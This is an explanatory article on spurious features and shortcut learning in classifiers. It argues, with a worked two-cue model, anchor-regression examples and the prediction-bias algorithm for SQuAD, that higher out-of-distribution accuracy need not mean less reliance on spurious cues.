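# Does better out-of-distribution accuracy mean less reliance on spurious features?

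## Out-of-distribution tests, spurious features and the inference between them

A machine-learning classifier is a program that learns from labelled examples how to label new ones. It might name the animal in a photograph or decide whether a chest X-ray shows pneumonia. Developers usually score such a model by its accuracy, the share of test examples it labels correctly. Many also test it on examples from a different source than the training data, such as photographs from another country or scans from another hospital. A model that does well on these tests is considered robust, and researchers often infer from its score that it also depends less on accidental patterns in its training data. But researchers can measure a model's dependence on a particular cue separately, and a model can score higher without depending less on that cue.

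### Cows on grass, camels on sand

*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) describes the field's stock example, a thought experiment in which someone trains a neural network to tell cows from camels. Most of the cow pictures show green pasture and most of the camel pictures show desert, because that is where people tend to photograph these animals. The network reaches a low error on its training pictures but fails on easy pictures of cows on a sandy beach, because it has learned to label green landscapes as cows and beige ones as camels. The cow half of the example has an earlier, real precedent in *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018), which printed the output of a commercial image tagger. The tagger's top five labels included "cow" for an animal in a pasture but not for cows at the seaside.

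A feature is any property of the input that a model can use for its predictions. Grass, in this example, is a spurious feature, which means it predicts the label in the training data but fails on some valid examples of the task. The animal's shape is a core feature, which belongs to the task and stays valid when the source of the data changes. A shortcut is a prediction rule that uses a spurious feature in place of core features, such as "green means cow". *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) observes that the literature treats "spurious" and "shortcut" largely as synonyms. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules, which is more useful when the question is what a model does with a cue.

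Ordinary training does nothing to discourage a network from relying on spurious features. The standard procedure, empirical risk minimisation (ERM), pools all the training examples and adjusts the model to minimise its average error on them. If background colour helps to lower that average, the model will learn to use it. Arjovsky and colleagues imagine pictures from two countries, with pasture behind 80% of the cows in one and 90% in the other. This difference suggests that the background is not part of what makes an animal a cow, but ERM cannot use it because the pictures are pooled.

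A debiasing method is a change to the training procedure or the data meant to reduce a model's reliance on a spurious feature. For the cows, a developer could collect more pictures of cows on sand, give extra weight to the few already in the dataset, or penalise the network during training whenever its answer changes with the background. Separate research communities work on the problem under different names, including distributionally robust optimisation, simplicity bias and the Clever Hans effect (after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to unrelated signals). Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, complain that researchers mostly cite work from their own community, although they all share the same goal.

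Reliance is how far a model's predictions depend on a given spurious feature. If replacing the pasture behind a cow with sand changes the model's answer to "camel", the model relies on the background. A network turns each picture into a list of numbers, its internal representation, and computes the label from those numbers. Being able to read "grass" off the representation does not establish whether the model uses it. *Complexity Matters* (2024) describes networks that retain a spurious feature in their representations even after they have learned the core feature well. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) describes networks that represent the core feature well and still rely on the spurious one.

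Two scores reflect reliance on a shortcut more directly than overall accuracy does. Prediction bias is the gap in performance between examples where the shortcut works (cows on grass, camels on sand) and examples where it does not. Worst-group accuracy is the model's accuracy on whichever of the four combinations of animal and background it classifies least accurately, perhaps camels on grass.

### What makes a feature spurious

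In statistics a spurious correlation is a non-causal one, but machine-learning researchers rarely use the term that way. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, surveyed 287 papers and found a causal definition in only 12. In 126 papers, the objection to spurious correlations was that they do not generalise to unseen data, and in 104 it was that they are irrelevant to the task. Both objections appear in some papers. Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022), in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, also appeal to relevance, describing spurious features as patterns "not inherently relevant to the learning problem". Which features are relevant depends on the task. Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022), in *Predicting is not Understanding*, point out that a model should prioritise shape over colour and texture when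 recognising birds, but that the opposite would be sensible for traffic signs.

The definition of "spurious" affects the inference from accuracy to reliance. If it means "does not hold in the new test data", a model that relies on spurious features will lose accuracy on that data almost by definition, so its score carries some information about reliance. If it means "not relevant to the label", the score need not reflect reliance. Grass is not part of a cow, for example, but it may predict cows well in photographs from another country, so a model that relies on it may still score well there.

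*Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka, 2026) formally defines spurious features relative to where the model will be deployed. It splits the input into a core part and a spurious part. The spurious part carries information about the target that the core part lacks in the training data, but not at deployment. A feature can therefore be spurious for one deployment and useful for another.

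*Think Twice* (Mikula, Štefánik and colleagues, 2023), a study of question-answering models, defines spurious features without reference to deployment. It counts a feature as spurious if at least one valid example of the task, an input with its correct label, is inconsistent with the feature, even if no dataset contains that example. Taken literally, this definition is very strict. Some cows have no horns, so horns would count as a spurious cue for "cow", though few people would want a classifier to ignore them. Hermann and colleagues point out that when a core feature and a shortcut feature are correlated, even the best possible classifier relies on the shortcut to some degree. They therefore compare a model's reliance with that of the optimal classifier instead of with zero.

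### Why researchers test out of distribution

Researchers usually test a model on a random portion of the available data that they held out of training. This portion is called in-distribution (ID) data because it comes from the same source as the training data. An ID test is good at detecting a model that has merely memorised its examples, but it cannot detect one that relies on grass to identify cows. If nine in ten of the collected cows stand on grass and nine in ten of the camels on sand, roughly the same will hold in any random portion, so the rule "green means cow" will be right about nine times in ten there too. Delzer and Bender describe how the high scores persist through model selection and final evaluation, and overstate how well the model will generalise.

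Geirhos and colleagues show the same thing with a toy dataset of stars and moons. The stars are always at the top right or bottom left of the image, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The moons are also smaller. A model could sort the images by shape, by position or by counting white pixels. If the test images follow the same pattern, ID scores can't distinguish these three rules. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified when it could return many different models with equally good ID scores. The model a developer gets may depend on something as arbitrary as the random numbers used to start training.

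Arjovsky and colleagues partly blame shuffling the data, which is "something that we do, not something that Nature does for us". Their example is MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The original data came from different writers under different conditions, and the makers of MNIST mixed the writers evenly across the training and test sets. This removed information that researchers could have used to find which patterns hold from one writer to the next.

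Out-of-distribution (OOD) data are test data for the same task that come from a different source than the training data, or that are split so that their statistics differ from those of the training data. Beery and colleagues used pictures from twenty camera traps, which are fixed cameras that take a picture when an animal passes. They trained on pictures that ten of the cameras took on even days. Pictures from the same ten cameras on odd days formed the in-distribution (ID) test, and pictures from nine other cameras formed the OOD test. The region and its species stay the same across the two tests but the backgrounds change, so a model that recognizes coyotes by a particular bush should be less accurate on the OOD test.

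Some OOD tests have a less clear design. *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* (2020) reserves the term for splits in which the training and test sets differ in features irrelevant to the task, such as the background, so whoever builds the split chooses which cue to alter. Language processing commonly uses the term more loosely. *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?* (Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues, 2025) describes OOD datasets in that field as existing datasets for the same task with a different origin, which may or may not alter the cue in question. Geirhos and colleagues list three conditions for a good OOD test: a clear shift in the data, a well-defined intended solution, and difficulty for most current models. A test can meet all three and still leave a given spurious correlation intact.

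A reversing shift is the other extreme. It is a change of source that makes the spurious feature point to the wrong label more often than the right one, as in pictures of cattle on dry ranches and camels in green zoos. Other shifts fall between the extremes, weakening the correlation without reversing it, and you can't tell from an average score which kind of shift produced it. D'Amour and colleagues therefore distinguish tests on shifted data from two more detailed kinds of test: stratified tests, which compare performance across subgroups, and contrastive tests, which alter one input at a time and check whether the output changes as it should.

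### The inference in two directions

Researchers reason from OOD accuracy to reliance and also from reliance to OOD accuracy:

- (a) OOD accuracy rose, so reliance on spurious features fell.
- (b) Reliance on a spurious feature fell, so OOD accuracy will rise.

A recent example of (a) comes from Tanaka and colleagues, who study how to choose an optimisation algorithm automatically for a given problem. Earlier work had found that models generalise better when their inputs are rescaled, and Tanaka and colleagues remark that one can interpret this improvement as an effect of suppressing shortcut learning. They do not rely on this interpretation, and test for the shortcut separately. Direction (b) motivates much of the work on debiasing. Arjovsky and colleagues, for example, write that a model should discard the link between cows and green backgrounds in order to generalise to new environments.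 *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) cites evidence that the gains from debiasing methods do not always persist under a genuine shift, and takes this as a sign that the methods have not fully eliminated the use of spurious features, an inference that is valid only if (b) is true.

Direction (a) fails when something other than lower reliance raised the score. For example, the model may have learned to recognize animal shapes better while still relying on grass just as much. Direction (b) fails when the spurious feature still helps on the OOD test, or when the debiasing method damages something else the model needs to perform well.

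Researchers usually take higher out-of-distribution accuracy as evidence that a debiasing method worked. If accuracy can rise while the model relies on spurious features as much as before, or more, a method may get credit for removing a shortcut the model still uses.

Some evaluations guard against this with several test sets. *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation* (2025) reports results on images that contain the shortcut equally often in every class, on clean images without it, and on OOD images. The first set directly tests reliance on the shortcut that the method is meant to remove. A gain on the OOD images alone could have other causes.

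Claims also differ in what they compare. Some concern one model before and after an intervention, such as the cow classifier with and without extra pictures of cows on sand. Others rank different models, as Štefánik and colleagues do when they rank question-answering models by OOD score and by reliance, then check whether the rankings agree. Evidence for one kind of claim does not carry over to the other. A large network trained on millions of varied pictures may recognise shapes better than a small one, and so both score higher on new data and rely less on backgrounds. Across such networks, higher OOD scores would go with lower reliance because general model quality affects both. That correlation would not show that applying a debiasing method to any one of them raises its OOD score. Accuracy on the line, the tendency of models with higher ID accuracy to have higher OOD accuracy, is also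 a pattern across models.

### Necessary but not sufficient

Mikula and colleagues explain the logical weakness of direction (a) in terms of features, which a model learns in order to map inputs to labels. They assume that any feature the model learns is consistent with the ID data. Because features are distributed across the network, researchers can't evaluate them directly and instead test the model on OOD data, assuming that a model with robust features will do well there too. But consistency with both the ID and OOD data is necessary, not sufficient, for a feature to be robust, because both datasets may lack a valid example that contradicts it.

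Suppose the training pictures come from Switzerland and the OOD pictures from Ireland. The breeds, cameras and light differ, so the change of source is real, but in both sets the cows stand on grass and the camels on sand. A model that has learned "green means cow" can do well on both, because neither set includes a cow on a beach to show that the rule is wrong. Mikula and colleagues add that datasets can share such biases because their makers used similar collection methods or annotators of similar background. A model that relies on the shared cue can then score higher on the OOD set while being more fragile on examples where the cue is misleading.

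A weaker conclusion does follow, because consistency is necessary for robustness. If the grass rule fails on the Irish pictures, grass is not a robust feature. Even this is easier to apply to a single feature than to a model, because researchers observe a model's average score over many examples. A classifier that uses only shape will also lose accuracy if the new pictures are blurred, so a loss of accuracy does not prove that a model uses a shortcut. Consistency is also all or nothing, whereas accuracy and reliance both come in degrees. The logical argument establishes that the inference can fail, but not how much a given change in reliance changes the score on a given test.

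## How a test score changes with reliance on a spurious feature: a worked model

When a model relies less on a spurious feature, its test score may rise or fall, depending on how well that feature predicts the label in the test data. A simple model with two cues makes this exact. Suppose each picture shows a cow (y = +1) or a camel (y = −1), in equal numbers, and a classifier receives two measurements of it:

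- The core cue, how cow-like the animal's shape looks, equals μy plus random noise.
- The spurious cue, how green the background is, equals γy plus random noise of its own.

The two noise terms are independent and normally distributed, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The positive number μ is core ability, meaning how well the classifier separates the two animals by shape. The number γ measures how strongly background is associated with animal in the pictures. It is large if cows nearly always stand on grass and camels on sand, zero if background and animal are unrelated, and negative under a reversing shift.

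The classifier multiplies the greenness by a weight w, adds the result to the shape cue, and predicts "cow" if the total is positive. In this model, w is the classifier's reliance on the background. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) analyse almost the same model, with many cues of each kind, in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*. They call cues like greenness "environmental" because the label produces these cues in their model, and they do not consider such a correlation strictly spurious.

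### Accuracy as a function of reliance

For a cow, the classifier's total averages μ + wγ. The variances of independent noise terms add up, so the noise in the total has variance 1 + w². The classifier is right whenever this noise does not push the total below zero. Camels are the mirror image, which gives the same accuracy for both animals:

accuracy = Φ( (μ + wγ) / √(1 + w²) )

Here Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z, so Φ(0) is 50% and Φ(1) is 84.1%. A larger w brings in more of whatever information the background carries, through the numerator, and also more of its noise, through the denominator. To see which effect is larger, differentiate the fraction with respect to w:

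slope = (γ − wμ) / (1 + w²)^(3/2)

The slope is positive when w is below γ/μ and negative when w is above it, so accuracy has a single peak at w = γ/μ. Here γ is the value in the test data. Given enough training examples, ERM finds the best weight for the value of γ in the training data, which may differ from the value in the test data.

Let μ = 1 and, in the training data, γ = 2, so that the background is a stronger cue than the shape. ERM then learns w = 2. The table compares this classifier with one that relies on the background much less (w = 0.5) and one that does not use it (w = 0).

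| γ in the test data | w = 0 | w = 0.5 | w = 2 (ERM) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (same as training) | 84.1% | 96.3% | 98.7% |
| 1 | 84.1% | 91.0% | 91.0% |
| 0.5 | 84.1% | 86.8% | 81.4% |
| 0 | 84.1% | 81.4% | 67.3% |
| −0.5 | 84.1% | 74.9% | 50.0% |

In the row for γ = 0.5, the background still points to the right animal but much more weakly than in training. A debiasing method that cuts the weight from 2 to 0.5 raises accuracy by more than five points, while one that cuts it to zero raises accuracy by less than three. Someone who ranked the two methods by their scores would wrongly conclude that the first had removed more of the shortcut. At γ = 1, removing all of the ERM classifier's reliance on the background lowers its accuracy by seven points.

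When γ = −0.5, the classifiers rank as most people would expect. The classifier that ignores the background does best, and the ERM classifier does no better than chance because the two cues cancel out on average.

The slope at w = 0 is γ, so a little reliance improves the score whenever the correlation keeps its sign, no matter how weak it has become. With γ = 0.5, every weight between 0 and about 1.33 gives a better score than no reliance.

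Some reliance on the background helps in this model because the shape cue is noisy and misleads the classifier on 16% of pictures. As μ grows, the best weight γ/μ shrinks towards zero. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, point out that noisy core features cannot fully explain why trained models use spurious ones. They built a task from handwritten digits in which the core features determine the label perfectly, and added a two-valued cue that plays the role of the background. A linear classifier still relied on the cue, and its accuracy on test data with the correlation fully reversed got worse as the training correlation got stronger. In such a task, relying on the cue has no benefit and can reduce accuracy. The two-cue model applies to tasks where a classifier using only the core features would make some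 errors that another cue could correct.

### Changes in core ability

So far only w has changed, but real interventions, such as a larger network or more varied training pictures, can also change μ. The ERM classifier scores 81.4% at γ = 0.5. If its core ability improves from μ = 1 to μ = 1.5 while w stays at 2, its accuracy rises to 86.8%. Cutting w to 0.5 while μ stays at 1 would give the same accuracy, so a researcher who saw only the rise from 81.4% to 86.8% could not tell which change had caused it.

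Higher accuracy under a reversing shift doesn't necessarily mean less reliance on the background either. At γ = −0.5, moving from μ = 1 and w = 2 to μ = 2 and w = 2.2 raises accuracy from 50% to 64.5%, although the classifier gives the background more weight. Reliance could also be measured by the gap between accuracy at γ = 0.5 and at γ = −0.5. That gap narrows in this example, from 31.4 points to 25.5, because a classifier that is better at shapes leaves fewer close cases for the background to decide. But accuracy under the reversing shift can rise even when both the weight and the gap increase. Moving from μ = 1 and w = 0.5 to μ = 1.5 and w = 1 doubles the weight and widens the gap from 11.9 points to 16.1, while accuracy rises from 74.9% to 76.0%.

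A single score gives one equation with two unknowns, μ and w. Even when γ is known exactly, a curve of (μ, w) pairs produces the same accuracy.

A second score can help. If we apply the inverse of Φ to the ID accuracy and to the OOD accuracy and subtract, μ cancels out:

Φ⁻¹(ID accuracy) − Φ⁻¹(OOD accuracy) = w(γ_train − γ_test) / √(1 + w²)

The two classifiers that score 86.8% at γ = 0.5 differ on this measure. The one with better core ability falls to that score from 99.3% on ID data, and the one that relies less on the spurious feature falls from 96.3%. But the calculation needs the value of γ in both datasets, and it assumes that shape is equally easy to read in both. That assumption fails if the new pictures are blurred.

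Yi, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Breaking Correlation Shift via Conditional Invariant Regularizer*, prove a similar result without assuming normal distributions. They consider shifts that change only how often each background occurs with each label. If a model's outputs for cows have the same distribution on grass as on sand, and likewise for camels, then its average loss is the same under every such shift. The w = 0 column is an example. They also bound the difference between a model's training loss and its OOD loss by the sum of the ordinary ID generalisation error and a measure of how much the model's loss varies between backgrounds within each class.

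This guarantee covers only the size of the change, so a classifier's score can change little and still be poor. At γ = 0.5, the classifier that ignores the background is as accurate as it was in training, but it is still less accurate than the one with w = 0.5, whose accuracy has dropped by almost ten points.

### When the inference is valid

Within the two-cue model it is possible to say exactly when a higher score implies lower reliance. Core ability must have stayed the same, and at least one of these conditions must hold:

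- In the test data the spurious cue is unrelated to the label or points the wrong way (γ ≤ 0).
- The classifier's starting weight was above the best weight for the test data (w > γ/μ).

Under the first condition, the slope is negative for every positive weight, so the score falls steadily as reliance grows. A higher score then implies less reliance, and reducing reliance always raises the score. A benchmark designer can try to build the test so that it meets this condition.

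The second condition is weaker. Accuracy has a single peak, so a classifier that starts above the best weight can improve only by reducing its weight, but reducing it too far can lower accuracy. At γ = 0.5, a classifier with w = 1 scores 85.6%, and removing all its reliance on the spurious feature lowers that to 84.1%. At this γ, only a classifier that starts above w = 1.33 is certain to gain from any reduction, including a complete one.

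An ERM baseline often meets the second condition. Its weight on the spurious feature is the best one for its training data, so it is too high for test data in which the correlation is weaker. This makes it reasonable to compare a debiased model with its ERM baseline, provided that debiasing did not change core ability. It does not justify comparing two debiased models, since either could already have a weight below the one at which the test score peaks.

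Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, support the γ = 0 case in a richer setting, linear regression with many core and spurious measurements. They pair each background with an unrelated foreground object and compute C, the covariance between the model's output and the background's original label. A model that ignores the background has C = 0. If outputs and labels are scaled to mean 0 and variance 1, the average squared error on the re-paired data is at least 2 − 2√(1 − C²), which is 0.27 for C = 0.5 and 0.8 for C = 0.8.

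The same analysis covers ridge regression, which penalises large weights. Bombari and Mondelli show that the penalty that gives the lowest ID error lies in a range where C is positive and still increases with the penalty. A developer who tunes the penalty on ID data will therefore get a model that relies somewhat on the spurious feature, even though the label in this setup depends only on the core feature.

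The requirement that core ability stay constant is harder to meet than it sounds. Khani and Liang (2020), in *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately*, study models with more parameters than training examples, and give a very small example. The target is y = 2z₁ + 2z₂, where z₁ and z₂ are core features, and the spurious feature is s = z₁ + αz₂. The only training example has z₁ = 1 and z₂ = 0, so it contains no information about z₂. Among all the models that fit this example, training picks the one with the smallest weights:

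1. Without the spurious feature, training gives z₁ a weight of 2 and z₂ a weight of 0.
2. With it, training gives z₁ and s a weight of 1 each. Because s contains αz₂, the model in effect gives z₂ a weight of α.

The correct weight for z₂ is 2. If α is between 0 and 4, the second model's weight is closer to 2, so removing the spurious feature increases the error on any test data in which z₂ varies. Removing it reduces the error if α is below 0 or above 4, and makes no difference if α is exactly 0 or 4.

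Khani and Liang also prove that no condition on the spurious feature and the target alone can guarantee that removing the feature reduces the error, even if the two are independent in both the training and the test data. This doesn't contradict the condition γ ≤ 0, because removing the spurious feature also changes what their model learns about the core features, which the two-cue calculation holds constant. They observed the effect in neural networks too. When they trained networks to detect lipstick in photographs of celebrities, with earrings as the spurious feature, removing the feature lowered average accuracy. However, the networks that kept it lost a substantial part of their accuracy when the feature was changed at test time.

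### Bounded and unbounded shifts

Developers rarely know what γ will be after deployment, so they may prefer the weight with the highest worst-case accuracy. If γ can take any value, that weight is zero. With any positive w, a sufficiently negative γ drives accuracy towards 0%, while a classifier that ignores the background stays at 84.1%. Rosenfeld and colleagues call the equivalent classifier in their model the optimal invariant predictor. They distinguish it from the Bayes classifier, which uses the environmental cues and is the most accurate classifier for a given source of data.

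If the developer knows that γ will stay between 0.5 and 2, the worst case is γ = 0.5, and the best weight on the background is also 0.5. This guarantees 86.8% accuracy, which is better than ignoring the background. If the range extends down to zero, the best weight is zero again, even if the shifts are bounded. Christiansen, Pfister and colleagues (2020) prove a comparable result for regression in *A causal framework for distribution generalization*. They compare predictors by their worst error over a set of possible interventions, which are changes to how the inputs arise. The causal predictor, which captures only the direct effect of the inputs on the outcome, is optimal if the set includes at least one intervention that makes the inputs independent of the hidden causes they share with the outcome. For linear models, it is also optimal if the interventions can be arbitrarily strong in every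 direction.

Outside these cases another predictor may do better, as Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues (2018), in *Anchor regression*, show with a worked example. A hidden variable H raises both an input X and an outcome Y:

Y = X + 2H + noise

The direct effect of X on Y is 1. But a high X is also a sign of a high H, so ordinary least squares, the regression counterpart of ERM, gives a coefficient of about 1.67. The extra 0.67 or so corresponds to reliance on a spurious correlation. In the test data, an outside influence shifts X by a fixed amount without affecting H.

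Anchor regression, the method that Rothenhäusler and colleagues propose, looks for a compromise. It uses a variable that recorded outside influences during training, such as the experimental batch, and penalises prediction errors that vary with it. A penalty strength of 1 gives ordinary least squares, and in this example a very large one gives the causal coefficient. They prove that the method minimises the worst-case error over shifts up to a size that the penalty determines. With a penalty strength of 5, that size is about 2.24 and the coefficient is 1.29. The equations of the example give these mean squared errors:

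| Shift in X | Causal (1) | Anchor regression (1.29) | Least squares (1.67) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.00 | 4.02 | 3.22 |
| 1.8 | 5.00 | 4.28 | 4.66 |
| 3 | 5.00 | 4.76 | 7.22 |
| 4 | 5.00 | 5.33 | 10.33 |

The causal coefficient has the same error at every shift, much like the classifier with w = 0. It has lower error than least squares only when the shift exceeds 2, and lower error than anchor regression only when the shift exceeds about 3.5. At smaller shifts, the model that doesn't use the spurious correlation has the higher OOD error. *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets* (2022) also warns that standard training may outperform causally motivated methods when shifts are small enough.

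The direction of the shift matters as well as its size. In a variant of the example where Rothenhäusler and colleagues shift the hidden variable instead of X, the causal coefficient does worse than least squares and anchor regression at every shift strength. Anchor regression protects against the kinds of shift that occurred in training, but not necessarily against others. In the gene experiments of *Achievable distributional robustness when the robust risk is only partially identified* (2025), it was optimal when the test data contained only kinds of shift seen in training, but fell behind least squares once the test data also included shifts in some new directions. Christiansen and colleagues prove more generally that a predictor tuned to one set of shifts can do worse than the causal one if the actual shifts fall outside that set.

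On real data, causal predictors have often been less accurate than models that use every feature, because the shifts were too mild, or of the wrong kind, to favour them. Nastl and Hardt (2024) selected the features that causally influence the target in a series of prediction tasks, and compared models trained on these with models trained on all available features. In every task, the models with all the features were more accurate both in and out of domain. The drop in accuracy between domains was also no smaller for the causal models, although the two-cue model predicts a smaller drop if causal features are stable. A reply, *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* (2025), argues that the causal features were not stable, because several of them changed their relation to the target between domains, while some non-causal features kept theirs. If so, the assumptions of the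 causal theory failed in these datasets, and the experiments leave open whether causal predictors generalise better where the assumptions hold.

A non-causal feature can be dependable. A symptom is an effect of a disease, but it is a good basis for diagnosis if the disease produces it in the same way everywhere. *Prediction-Intervention Games and Invariant Sets* (Kühne, Schur and Peters, 2026) studies people who change their own characteristics in response to a predictor, such as drivers who want a cheaper insurance premium. The paper proves that, for two common types of goal these people might have, adding certain effects of the outcome to a predictor based on the outcome's causes never makes it worse. The added effects must be ones that nobody can manipulate, directly or indirectly.

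Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026), in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, give two reasons why ERM frequently beats invariant predictors on realistic benchmarks. The training sources usually do not contain enough information to identify which features are invariant, and a model restricted to those features may predict poorly on the particular target. In linear regression, if several candidate predictors' errors on the target differ by Δ, a developer needs on the order of 1/Δ labelled target examples to pick the best one, and no procedure can reliably do so with fewer. Causal knowledge is most useful under large shifts, because they tend to make Δ large. After a small shift, the candidates' scores may be too close for a modest test set to separate them.

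## Measuring reliance separately from accuracy

A single accuracy score cannot separate reliance on a spurious feature from core ability, so researchers measure reliance with other tests. A behavioural test compares a model's scores on examples where the shortcut works and examples where the shortcut fails. A counterfactual test changes the feature in an example and records how the model's output changes. Researchers also train small classifiers, called probes, to detect the feature in a model's internal representation.

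### The prediction-bias algorithm

Mikula and colleagues measure prediction bias with a behavioural test. They designed it for extractive question answering, in which a model receives a question and a passage and has to pick out the words of the passage that answer the question. Their test data are the 10,570 validation questions of SQuAD, a widely used dataset of questions about Wikipedia articles. One suspected shortcut is to choose words that stand close to the question's own words in the passage. The algorithm measures a model's reliance on it in four steps:

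1. A heuristic, which is a short program, scores every example for the suspected feature. Here it counts the words between the correct answer and the nearest question word.
2. A threshold splits the examples into two parts. With a threshold of 7, the part with more distant answers contains 1,651 questions.
3. The algorithm draws 800 examples at random from each part and computes the share that the model answers exactly right. It does this 100 times. This repeated drawing, called bootstrapping, indicates how much each score varies by chance.
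4. It takes a low estimate of the better score (the 2.5% quantile of the 100 results) and a high estimate of the worse one (the 97.5% quantile). The distance between them is the prediction bias, or zero if the two ranges overlap.

Suppose a model answers 85% of the questions correctly in one part and 75% in the other. With draws of 800, the low estimate of the better score is about 82.5% and the high estimate of the worse score is about 78%, so the algorithm reports a prediction bias of about 4.5 points instead of 10. Mikula and colleagues give a probability of 0.975 × 0.975, or about 95%, that the true gap is at least as large as the reported one. Because the method is cautious, a model with a true gap of five points may get a prediction bias of zero.

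A badly placed threshold puts examples where the shortcut works into the part where it is supposed to fail, which narrows the gap. Mikula and colleagues therefore try many thresholds, in steps of 1 for most heuristics, and keep the one that gives the largest prediction bias for a model based on BERT, a language model from 2018. Each part must normally contain at least 1,600 examples, twice the size of a draw, but they relax this rule when only one threshold makes a significant difference. The heuristic that measures how similar the question and answer are in wording leaves only 954 examples in the worse part.

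This search may miss the widest gap, so Mikula and colleagues describe prediction bias as a lower bound. They also reuse the same thresholds for models trained on other datasets, whose widest gaps may occur at different thresholds. However, because the search keeps the largest of several noisy gaps, it tends to favour thresholds at which chance has widened the gap. The 95% figure strictly applies only to a threshold chosen in advance. It is also a bound on the performance gap, which can be larger or smaller than the model's reliance on the shortcut.

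### What the gap identifies

Suppose a model uses the shortcut on a fraction r of examples, and on the rest answers correctly with probability c. Where the shortcut works, it gives the right answer on all of the fraction r. Where the shortcut fails, it gives the wrong answer on all of them. The model's accuracy is then:

- r + (1 − r)c where the shortcut works
- (1 − r)c where it fails

The difference is r because core ability cancels out. Under these assumptions, the gap therefore measures reliance exactly, however good the model is at the task.

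But the two parts may not be equally difficult. A long distance between the answer and the question's words, for example, may also make a passage harder to follow. If the model's core ability gives the right answer with probability c₁ in one part and c₂ in the other, the gap becomes:

gap = r + (1 − r)(c₁ − c₂)

With r = 0.2, c₁ = 0.85 and c₂ = 0.75, the model scores 88% where the shortcut works and 60% where it fails. The gap is 28 percentage points, although the model uses the shortcut on only 20% of examples. The same two scores could come from a model that uses the shortcut on 28% of examples and is otherwise equally accurate on both parts, or from one that never uses it, if the examples where the shortcut fails are much harder. Differences in difficulty can also hide reliance, since the gap is zero when r = 0.2, c₁ = 0.65 and c₂ = 0.9.

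The formula also assumes that a model follows the shortcut on some examples and ignores it on others. The classifier in the two-cue model instead weighed both cues on every picture, and its gap could narrow because it got better at recognising shapes. Psychologists have a third way to combine two influences, the process dissociation procedure, which Larry Jacoby developed to separate automatic from deliberate memory. *Racial bias in implicit danger associations generalizes to older male targets* applies it to a task in which people see a face and then have to say whether an object is a gun or a tool. It assumes that the automatic response decides the answer only when deliberate control fails:

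control = P(correct | cue helps) − P(wrong | cue misleads)

automatic = P(wrong | cue misleads) / (1 − control)

If a cow-or-camel classifier scored 88% and 60%, these equations would give a control of 0.48 and an automatic tendency of 0.77. Raising control to 0.7 would cut the accuracy gap from 28 points to 16, even if the automatic tendency stayed the same. Balota (2026) writes in *Attention, memory and consciousness* that the procedure needs strong assumptions, such as independence of the two processes, and that these have been controversial. But converting an accuracy gap into a rate of shortcut use requires some assumption about how the model combines its cues.

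### Natural difficulty and the choice of score

To estimate how much of a gap comes from difficulty, Mikula and colleagues measured the same gap in people. Three annotators answered each SQuAD validation question, so one annotator's answers can be scored against another's. The human baseline is the smallest gap from any such comparison. They found a considerable difference in natural difficulty for only one feature, answer length, probably because it is harder to decide exactly where a long answer begins and ends. Reducing a model's prediction bias is meaningful only down to the human level.

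If the human gap equals the model's own difference in difficulty, d = c₁ − c₂, the formula gives reliance as r = (gap − d) / (1 − d). In the example above, a human gap of 0.1 gives (0.28 − 0.1) / 0.9, or 0.2. This is only an estimate, because people and models may find different examples hard.

Wrong answers can also help separate reliance from difficulty. *CogBattery* (2026) gave language models a text version of the Stroop test, in which the task is to name the colour of a word that itself names a colour. The models' accuracy fell from 92.6% when the word and the colour matched to 55.5% when they conflicted, while humans' fell from 97.6% to 92.5%. On the conflicting trials, the models answered with the word itself 37.6% of the time and humans 4.2%. The models' rate nearly equals their 37-point gap, as the formula predicts if difficulty plays little part. This is strong evidence that the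 models were following the word, because if they had merely found these trials hard, they would also have made more mistakes of other kinds.

The gap can also narrow because the model gets worse where the shortcut works. Suppose that debiasing lowers a model's score there from 88% to 75% and leaves its score where the shortcut fails at 60%. The gap falls from 28 points to 15, but the model hasn't improved on either part. Mikula and colleagues therefore report the score on the part where the model does worse alongside the prediction bias. They also warn against ranking a model's reliance on two different features when the values are close.

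In a follow-up study, Štefánik and colleagues report the relative drop in accuracy instead of the absolute gap, which amounts to dividing the gap by the score on the part where the shortcut works. This can change the ranking:

| | Shortcut works | Shortcut fails | Absolute gap | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger model | 90% | 72% | 18 points | 20% |
| Weaker model | 60% | 45% | 15 points | 25% |

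The relative drop is the share of a model's success that depends on the shortcut being available. It helps when comparing models of very different quality, since a model that gets little right cannot have a large absolute gap. However, it also depends on core ability, even when the two parts are equally difficult. With r = 0.2, the relative drop is 23% for a model with c = 0.85 and 33% for one with c = 0.5. A model can therefore lower its relative drop by getting better at the task while using the shortcut just as often. Values from the two studies are not directly comparable.

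### Altering the feature

A behavioural test compares different examples, which may differ in more than the suspected feature. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) examines this problem in reward models, which score a language model's responses so that developers can train it to give better ones. Suppose someone compares a reward model's average scores for positive and negative film reviews. If the negative reviews also contain more typos, the comparison also measures the effect of typos. It could indicate a large effect of sentiment even if sentiment had no effect on the scores.

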